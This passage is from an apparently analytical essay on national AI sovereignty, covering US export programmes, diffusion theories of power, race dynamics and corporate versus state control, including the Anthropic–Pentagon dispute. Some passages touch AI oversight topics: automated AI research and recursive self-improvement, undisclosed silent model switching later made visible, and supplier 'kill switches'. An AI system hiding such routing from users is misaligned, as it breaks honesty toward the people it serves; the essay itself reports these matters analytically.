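The American AI Exports Program is the closest thing to a standing American offer. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invites groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. The government then promotes approved packages to foreign buyers. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

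A buyer may get a working system sooner, because approved packages can receive priority in licensing and help with finance. But the listed benefits go to the exporters, and only when American officials think they serve the national interest. Under the notice, approval does not guarantee an export licence, so a foreign government could choose a package that the American government had recommended and still not receive the chips. The listed benefits also do not include a promise to keep the system running once the buyer depends on it.

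The rules also limit how far a partner can use the programme to develop its own suppliers. A model's owner must normally be at least 51% American, though a foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it. In exceptional cases a foreign "National Champion" may provide the models, but only in a package for its home country. Mistral could therefore supply a closed model to France under this exception, but not to Germany. Tanner and colleagues had warned in February that a "full-stack" offer might seem take-it-or-leave-it. The notice, published in April, lets a buyer take only some of the layers, which makes it more flexible than they feared.

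Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, offers cooperation on minerals, energy, chips and infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) reports that it grew from seven countries in December 2025 to 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU joined in June, and the European Commission expects more resilient supply chains and new opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Membership could help a country if China withheld critical minerals. It would help much less against another order like the one in June 2026, because the US issued that order and leads the group.

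Partners may also have to give up some freedom to regulate AI and to join other initiatives. By August, 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That month Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department would tell those countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover the middle-power alliance that Brookings proposes. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

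Some countries have negotiated their own terms. The United Arab Emirates has a formal assurance agreement covering the partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The Emiratis own the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft runs it and handles compliance. In its wider AI partnership with Washington, the UAE accepted American export controls and limits on its work with China. The firmest commitments in these arrangements are those the customer makes to the supplier's government.

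### Whether a stronger state would keep its promise

Even a well-drafted guarantee might bind the United States only while it suited Washington. If an American president decided that national security required another cutoff, no panel could force the government to restore access to the models. Satellite navigation shows how allies respond to this risk. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances are "never fully credible", and think AI is a harder case because the technology belongs to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors.

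Galileo is evidence against the view that dependence can only be managed, because it gave Europe an alternative to American GPS. But to escape dependence on American AI, Europe would have to pay again for every new generation of models. A ten-year-old satellite can still be useful for navigation, but a language model that old would be almost worthless.

The best reply to the objection is that a promise can be useful even if it can be broken. A government that breaks a published agreement with its allies hurts its own companies' sales and gives every other customer a reason to leave. American laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and American chip companies need Dutch machines and Korean memory. These risks did not prevent the June order, but it broke no access agreement, and Washington lifted it within three weeks.

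A fallback also reduces the losses from a broken promise. Suppose a supplier state demands a policy change that would cost its customer €500 million, and threatens to cut off models worth €10 million a day to that customer. Without a fallback, the customer would lose as much in 50 days as it would by giving in. If domestic models could replace 70% of the lost value, this would take about 167 days, leaving more time to find another supplier or for the dispute to end. The guarantee and the fallback therefore support each other, since notice gives the state time to switch, and being able to switch weakens the threat.

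Frazier doubts that managed dependence will last. He expects that as AI becomes more important to national power, politicians will treat any foreign input as an unacceptable weakness. He may be right about the politics of rich countries, but a country that wants independence may still be unable to afford it.

The reply is much weaker for countries that have neither a fallback nor anything their supplier needs. The Netherlands has ASML and South Korea has its memory chips, both of which suppliers need. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract a $1 billion data-centre project from Microsoft and G42, but those companies could build the next one elsewhere.

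## The view that AGI is the wrong measure of national power

Bargaining for access to the best foreign models is worthwhile only if those models are a main source of national strength, and several scholars doubt that they are. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks states gain power by using a technology widely, whoever invented it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to absorb even very capable AI slowly. Critics of the "AI race", some of whom expect AGI soon, think governments are creating the danger they fear by treating AGI development as a contest.

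### Why Ding puts use before invention

According to a review published by the IMF (2024), Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues against the "leading sectors" theory of how industrial revolutions shift power, which historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised. The theory holds that the first country to master an important new industry gains a near-monopoly that lets it overtake its rivals. A government that believes this will spend heavily on the newest research and try to stop its secrets from leaking abroad.

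Ding thinks the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most of the economy and work well with other inventions. Electricity is the usual example. He says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that nearly every sector could adopt such a technology, so a country benefits most by getting it into ordinary firms. This can take decades, because firms have to reorganise their work and find people who understand the technology. Ding calls the system that trains these people "skill infrastructure". It included mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and computer science degrees in the computer age.

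A country with a better AI model may gain less from it than a country that uses a weaker model more widely. Suppose country A has a model that raises output by 30% wherever firms use it, but they use it in only a tenth of the economy. Country B's model raises output by only 20%, but firms use it in half the economy. A's total output rises by 3% and B's by 10%.

### Japan's lead in electronics

Ding's most recent historical case is the rivalry between Japan and the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other fast-growing industries. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake their country, as the leading-sector theory predicts, but it did not.

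Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster and further through the American economy. American universities had made software engineering a subject that large numbers of students could learn, so banks, shops and insurers could hire people to adapt computers to their work. The benefits took a long time to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity surged in the 1990s, but computers did not change Japan's service industries enough to have the same effect there.

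In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, David Kang offers the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people. He also blames its politicians for avoiding reform, and calculates that its economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that the Japanese challenge was real, because in the early 1990s Japan's output per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%.

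These two figures cannot use the same measure. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per head would give it only about 43% of American total output. The 71% probably reflects the high value of the yen at the time. Kang's point about size therefore still holds. Japan's case is better evidence that leading industries are not enough to overtake a rival than that diffusion made the difference. Ding's account of the late nineteenth century only partly avoids this problem. Germany led in chemistry while the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, but the United States was also much larger than Germany.

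### What diffusion means for AI and for dependence

Ding's theory favours the United States in AI because it has more software engineers than China and its companies make greater use of digital technology. China has been catching up in research spending, scientific papers and patents, which the leading-sector theory treats as signs of future power, but Ding gives these less weight. He thinks Washington worries too much about advanced technology leaking to China, and calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers.

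Others who emphasize diffusion are less sure that America is ahead. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, the technology analyst Paul Triolo thought China had major advantages in deploying AI at scale, including its long-term energy planning. People who agree to measure use instead of invention can therefore still disagree about which country is stronger.

The theory is encouraging for middle powers. Canada could gain more from an American or Chinese model than the country that built it, if Canadian firms and public services learned to use it well. Training technicians and reforming hospitals would then do more for national power than building a domestic frontier laboratory.

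However, Ding is explaining productivity, and a country can become more productive while becoming easier to coerce. The supplier of a closed AI model can cut off a country's access to it, whereas the foreign inventors of the generator could not switch off power stations that a country had built for itself. As Hirschman argued about trade, the more a country gains by using the model widely, the more influence the supplier has. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in the roundtable whether dependence on foreign platforms and standards could create bottlenecks that a theory focused on domestic institutions would miss. Open-weight models running on domestic chips would reduce this exposure.

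Daniel Drezner's main objection is that the theory is hard for governments to use. He says it explains past transitions well but cannot identify the next general-purpose technology in advance, and that a lag of decades is far beyond any politician's horizon. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, for example by counting the fields of technology whose patents mention an invention. For AI, the lag is probably a bigger problem than identification, because so many industries already use the technology. A government that neglected training in 2026 might not see the harm in its growth figures until the 2040s.

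### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, extend this way of thinking from great powers to society as a whole. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and escape ordinary constraints.

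Narayanan's slides on the essay divide a technology's path into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users find uses for the products, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that reads X-rays better than any radiologist. A company still has to connect it to hospital records, doctors have to learn when to trust it, and somebody has to decide who pays when it misses a tumour. Training a better model shortens only some of this work.

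In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A developer can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight without those people using it for anything important. According to the guide, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly give that figure only for the free version and put paying users at under 7%, which is still low. The guide also cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so they illustrate the lag between deployment and diffusion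 but don't show how long it is now.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, which gives governments and organisations many chances to shape the outcome. A government decides whether a model may prescribe drugs or screen benefit claims on its own territory, wherever the developer is based. It therefore keeps this part of what Krasner calls domestic sovereignty even if another country builds AGI first.

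The June 2026 order shows the limits of that control. Any government could have banned Fable 5 within its borders, but only the American government could keep it available. The state where people use a model and the state where its developer works share power over deployment, but only the developer's state can deny the model to everyone abroad.

### What the capability gains of 2026 change

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. The 2026 advances in mathematics and programming therefore do not refute them. A weakness of this position is that no benchmark result can count against it. Rapid change in organisations would be better evidence against it, for example if hospitals reorganised around AI within two or three years instead of twenty.

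Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied. In spring 2025, the professionals had been about 20 points per question ahead. A tie is consistent with the prediction, though it may not last. If the bots pull clearly ahead, that will weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that few human abilities leave AI much room for improvement, but it would largely not affect their claim that institutions change slowly.

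Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is a more serious challenge. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it would not produce superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Narayanan gave this exception more prominence in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He also explained why he was not very worried about it.

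There is some evidence that AI research is becoming more automated. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people supervised the work. AI also spreads unusually easily in an AI laboratory, because the staff understand the technology and no regulator has to approve each use.

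The best reply to both Ding and Narayanan is that AI which automates research may not diffuse like electricity. Each country needed engineers to redesign its factories around the electric motor, whereas an AI agent can itself write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and correct its own mistakes. Ding's mechanism depends on skilled people being scarce, but AGI, by most definitions, would be able to do their work. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because its ability to replicate itself could become the main driver of its diffusion.

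A large enough lead in capability could also make up for slow adoption. If country A's model tripled output wherever firms used it, using it in a tenth of the economy would raise total output by 20%, twice country B's gain. Some kinds of power require hardly any adoption across the economy. An intelligence agency with the best model for finding software flaws can use it before most businesses do.

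Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also has external limits, since a drug has to go through trials and a new chip design needs a factory. They are probably right about most of the civilian economy, where law, habit and physical equipment will slow even a very capable system. Their argument is weaker for software research and cyber operations, which a few specialists can change without anyone else's cooperation. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI a normal technology.

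*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakış, 2026) sets out what each side has to assume. It describes eight possible futures, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. If progress levels off, governments should prioritize adoption, much as Ding recommends. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, even a narrow lead could be decisive. A government unsure which future it faces has reason to invest in both adoption and research, though most middle powers can afford far more adoption than research.

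### How policy can create a race

Critics of race thinking ask how governments' expectations of AGI affect what governments do. An early example is *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on technological risk, and the philosopher Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, running one and somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm, because people who think the winner takes everything have less patience for safety work or for agreement with rivals. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to the claim that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, and questioned the evidence that China was in such a race.

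International-relations scholars call the political part of this process securitisation. Max (2025) explains in *High vs. Low AGI* that leaders describe an ordinary commercial matter as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. This works only if their audience accepts the description. For example, American officials have told European companies that Chinese AI hardware endangers their security, but companies that have used it for years without trouble may not agree.

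Triolo describes an apparent "self-fulfilling prophecy" that could lead to a real race. American officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and from October 2022 they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies and officials responded by working harder on domestic chips and AI. Americans could then point to that effort as proof that China was racing.

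He estimates that it has caused hundreds of billions of dollars in disruption to chip companies, though he does not explain how he arrived at the figure, and adds the damage from China's retaliatory restrictions on rare earths and other minerals. He also thinks the rivalry has obstructed international work on AI safety. He fears most for Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to reaching AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

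American policy cannot be the whole explanation. In 2017, five years before the chip controls, China announced that it wanted to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Triolo expected rapid progress towards AGI, so he cannot dismiss leaders' worries about it as baseless. His argument is more convincing as a claim that the two countries would have competed in AI anyway, but could have left more room for trade and for cooperation on shared dangers.

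*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how both governments were moving towards bans on each other's models by mid-2026. Such a ban would hurt American companies, since Chinese open models reportedly had more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Washington might then press its allies to join the boycott, as it did with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. MacCarthy thinks the June order would make them hard to persuade, because other countries had just seen American models disappear overnight. He proposes that both countries test all models for the same dangers, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control, and let those that pass compete.

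### The talks of September and November 2026

MacCarthy hoped that a planned US–China dialogue could begin this work. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

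These talks are evidence that leaders have some choice. Trump had said that whoever wins AI wins, yet he was willing to discuss limits with the other main competitor. An incident channel could also be useful even if the two countries didn't trust each other much. If an AI agent in one country accidentally broke into a power company in the other, officials could use the channel to explain what happened before anyone retaliated.

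The talks settled very little else. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would include common testing or how either side would check compliance. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Talking also requires little of a government, and both countries can keep building the most capable AI they can while they talk. The meetings show that rivalry does not rule out diplomacy, but it is still unclear whether either leader would accept a slower pace of development.

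### Acting on what rivals believe

The hardest objection for critics of treating AGI as a race is that a government has to plan for what its rivals believe, even if those beliefs are wrong. An American president who agreed with Ding that AGI would take decades to change the balance of power would still have to worry about Chinese leaders who feared a sudden defeat. Neither side can easily prove that it is not racing, because a company can train models for medicine and cyberwarfare in the same building.

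This is a good reason to prepare for attack, but not necessarily by racing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack on AGI development. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack is likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure rivals by being open and sharing technology. If mistaken beliefs are the danger, reassurance addresses it most directly, and a faster programme could make those beliefs worse. Reassurance is also risky, because a rival might accept the shared technology and keep its own work secret.

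Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, explain that a conventional arms-control treaty would be hard to verify because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to both commercial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Governments could encourage companies to join by paying more for compliant systems and shutting others out of their markets.

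Such an arrangement might make war between the producer states less likely, but it could leave other states with less say over their own AI. A middle power that wanted to buy or sell advanced systems would have to follow standards it had not helped write. Whether it depended on those markets would matter more than whether anyone had built AGI.

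## The view that companies threaten sovereignty more than foreign states do

The AI cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would include companies alongside governments. Some political scientists and technology scholars think companies already hold too much of the power that sovereignty is supposed to reserve for states. They doubt that governments can regain that power by buying "sovereign AI" from the same companies, and ask whether citizens gain anything when their own government takes control instead.

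### Bremmer's technopolar order

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, set out the best-known version of the argument in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. In his summary, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he writes that territorial states have dominated world politics since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, but that a few very large technology companies are now taking away their control of societies, economies and even national security. He calls the result a "technopolar" order. In an extract in The Living Library, his latest example at the time is that social-media companies shut out a sitting president after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

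Krasner's history makes Bremmer's starting point doubtful, because states never had the exclusive control he thinks they are losing. The Balkan bondholders' committees that Krasner describes were private, as AI companies are. AI does add difficulties for states, though. Bremmer argues that only a few companies have the data, compute and talent to build advanced models, and that any rules a government writes for today's models will be out of date before they take effect.

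Bremmer revised the theory in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. He accepts that states fought back, for example with export bans on advanced chips. This hurt companies that relied on open markets, such as Apple, and helped "national champions" with close ties to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir. Some technology leaders who had tried to escape the state now tried to capture it. Elon Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Donald Trump win the 2024 election. Bremmer now sees a United States where companies and government are fusing, a China where companies serve the Communist Party, and everyone else caught between the two. The revised theory makes a weaker claim about companies defeating states, but it is worse news for other countries, which cannot play Silicon Valley off against Washington if the two act together.

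A small incident in June 2026 shows the kind of rule a company can make on its own. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it told users whenever it sent a request about hacking or biology to an older model. It did not tell them when it switched models because a request looked like distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that researchers objected and that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. The criticism worked quickly, but only because people noticed the switch. The "soft kill switch" that Gupta fears would use much the same technique.

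### Sovereignty sold as a service

Governments that want more control over AI often buy that control from the companies they depend on. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this market from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give customers more say over where data stays and who runs the machines, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence".

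Nvidia did much to popularise the term "sovereign AI". In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a conference in Paris that all countries should build their own AI. The company sells "AI factories", ready-designed data centres that include chips, networking and software, and can install some of them in as little as 90 days. By June 2026 it had led or supported such projects in 25 countries, and sovereign AI reportedly brought in about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. A national telecoms company often runs the site, so data stays in the country, and local developers may get powerful chips for the first time. But a customer who wanted to switch to AMD or Intel chips would have to rewrite a lot of code, and would still be buying from an American company.

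In cloud computing, what the customer gets depends on who operates the system:

- **The American company runs it, with extra controls.** Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time. American law still applies to the operator. Microsoft and Amazon implicitly admit this when they promise to contest in court any order to suspend their European services.
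- **A local company runs it with American technology.** In France, S3NS uses Google's cloud software and Bleu uses Microsoft's. This arrangement is meant to block American demands for data, but both operators still rely on the American company's product.
- **Local staff with security clearance run a disconnected system.** Some of these systems have no internet connection at all. They offer the best protection against a cutoff, so armed forces and intelligence agencies use them, though Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how disconnected they really are.

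OpenAI sells access to its models but keeps ownership of them, and customers cannot inspect or modify them. Its OpenAI for Countries programme had 18 projects under way by June 2026. Some build data centres that can run its models inside the partner country, and others bring ChatGPT into schools. Iceland traded language data for access. OpenAI runs the programme in coordination with the US government and presents it as a defence against "authoritarian versions of AI". Its first major infrastructure partner was nonetheless the United Arab Emirates, which the American organisation Freedom House rates "not free".

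OpenAI also unilaterally shelved Stargate UK, a data-centre project that was part of Britain's plans for sovereign AI. A country can therefore lose promised capacity through a company's business decision alone.

Smaller companies offer alternatives, but most also build on foreign technology. One American company, MeetKai, advertises itself as "the only end-to-end provider ensuring true sovereignty". Critics call this sort of marketing "sovereignty washing". The criticism is fair when a vendor promises independence, but less so when a hospital only wants to keep its records under local law, which many of these products can help with. The HAI survey describes what companies sell and does not measure how dependent any customer became. It recommends that countries buy whatever gives them more choices later, including open-source models, without giving up access to frontier AI.

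### Sovereignty for whom?

A state could stop using all foreign vendors and still leave its citizens with no say over AI. *Re-Coding Agency* (2025), published by the Washington think tank New America, raises the question "sovereignty for whom?" It suggests that spending on national computing clusters may transfer public money to technology elites, domestic as well as foreign, and may also strengthen authoritarian governments. India's digital public infrastructure, for example, may bring more people into public services while making it easier for the state to watch them.

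This criticism draws on the idea of digital colonialism, which holds that technology companies take data and cheap labour from poorer countries and sell them finished products, much as colonial powers took cotton and sold back cloth. The essay's main example is microwork, the small online tasks, such as labelling pictures, that help to train and maintain AI systems. It calls these workers the "janitorial class of AI". Microwork gives a country a way into the industry, but the profits go elsewhere. The colonial comparison fits this trade better than it fits political rule, because a country can cancel a contract with a company, whereas colonies had no such way to end foreign rule. A domestic champion could also pay its microworkers just as badly.

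Rules that keep data inside a country are one response. New America cites the researcher Arindrajit Basu, who defends them as a rational answer to the concentration of the world's data on American servers. These rules protect citizens from a foreign company but not from their own ministries. Gupta worries that governments will take data they collected for welfare payments and use it to select targets for the security services. She wants parliaments to authorise any such change of use, and says Kenya's courts set a precedent in a case about Huduma Namba, the national digital identity scheme.

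New America asks about popular sovereignty, the people's control over their government, whereas most of the debate is about a government's freedom from outside control. A policy can increase one while reducing the other. For example, a government could become more independent by moving its benefits system from an American cloud to a domestic one, then make its citizens less free by using that system to track political opponents.

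### Starlink and the attack on Crimea

Bremmer's main example of technopolar power is Musk's refusal to provide satellite service for a Ukrainian attack in 2022. SpaceX had sent Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion, when the country faced a communications blackout, and they helped keep its government and army connected. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that naval drones could strike Russian ships. He refused because he feared escalation, and Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

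Ukraine kept its legal authority to attack the ships but lacked the practical means, because it relied on a service it could not replace in time. It lost strategic autonomy through the same service that had earlier helped it survive.

The case is weaker evidence that companies can defy their home state. In Bremmer's account, the Pentagon tried to persuade Musk, but a formal order would have been a better test of whether it could command him. Musk also declined to extend a service, which is a less drastic use of power than withdrawing one that was already running.

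The lack of accountability is much clearer. An American president might also have refused to help with the raid for fear of escalation, but voters and Congress could have held the president responsible. Musk answered to neither country's voters. Gupta imagines a harder case, in which two states at war both run their armed forces on Amazon's cloud. The company's board could affect the outcome by deciding whom to serve, and no treaty requires it to stay neutral or to give notice before cutting off service.

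### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic refused a direct demand from its own country's armed forces. It let the US military use its Claude models, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that he met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

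President Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement instead of invoking a rarely used law on supply-chain security.

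Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the government's record "slim" and set aside a supply chain risk designation made under one law. She found it to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. The Pentagon can therefore go on removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

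The main question in the appeal was whether Anthropic might "manipulate" its product to stop it from working. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It said good intentions made no difference, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" meant something deceptive, like sabotage, and did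 not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

If, as the majority reasoned, a supplier's control over future versions of a model is a security risk to the world's most powerful military, it is at least as great a risk to a foreign defence ministry that buys the same closed model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

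So far neither the government nor Anthropic has been able to command the other. The government has stopped buying from Anthropic, at a cost the company puts at billions of dollars in lost business, but it has not forced the company to serve it without limits. For the Pentagon, signing another contract was evidently much easier than changing the software. It had a new supplier, OpenAI, within hours, but it allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

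People disagree about which side was more accountable. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses. The democratic case for this is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Neither argument offers much to people in other countries. The contested limit on surveillance protected Americans, so a German or a Brazilian would have gained nothing from it even if Anthropic had won.

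### The reported request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report.

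In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the findings to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

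VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks had gone on since the summer. Google had also reported progress, though less, and the companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough compute. Officials feared that China might steal the work. The government asked for a pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

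If the agency did ask, it seems to have relied on persuasion. The companies felt free to argue publicly against slowing research, although they knew from the June 2026 order that the government could compel them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the administration's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not say what legal power it used.

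The episode is good evidence that the state depends on these companies. The NSA has some of the world's best code-breakers, yet private laboratories made the discoveries that alarmed it, and it learned of them because the companies reported them. The agency may already have known of these weaknesses, but its alarm makes that less likely.

Keeping the methods secret was reasonable, since publishing them would have helped attackers. VandeHei considers the government's conduct "smart, proactive thinking". But two or three companies and a few American officials decided when everyone else would learn of a problem with encryption used worldwide. French banks and Indian ministries had no part in that decision. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew earlier, now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

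### Whether the home state is still in charge

Bremmer's critics can reply that every AI company has a home state that can give it orders. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the security services. In the United States, the Commerce Department took two models off the market with a letter in June, and the Pentagon has shut Anthropic out of defence work. Gupta calls this "the strategic gravity of the home state". She points out that Anthropic could go to an American court, where it won an early injunction, but a foreign military customer could not. On this view, a country that fears American AI companies has reason to fear mainly the US government.

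But the American state also needs the companies. After the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, it turned to OpenAI, and by 2 May it had agreements with seven companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. It did not build a frontier model of its own. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls in June, it obtained concessions including early access to Anthropic's models and computing power for government research, both of which it needed the company to provide.

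A government with several suppliers can punish any one of them. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking the same label. That threat works as long as at least one leading developer agrees. If they all refused, excluding them would mean giving up the best models. The same would be true if a single company built AGI well before its competitors, although the government would then also have a much stronger motive to take the company over.

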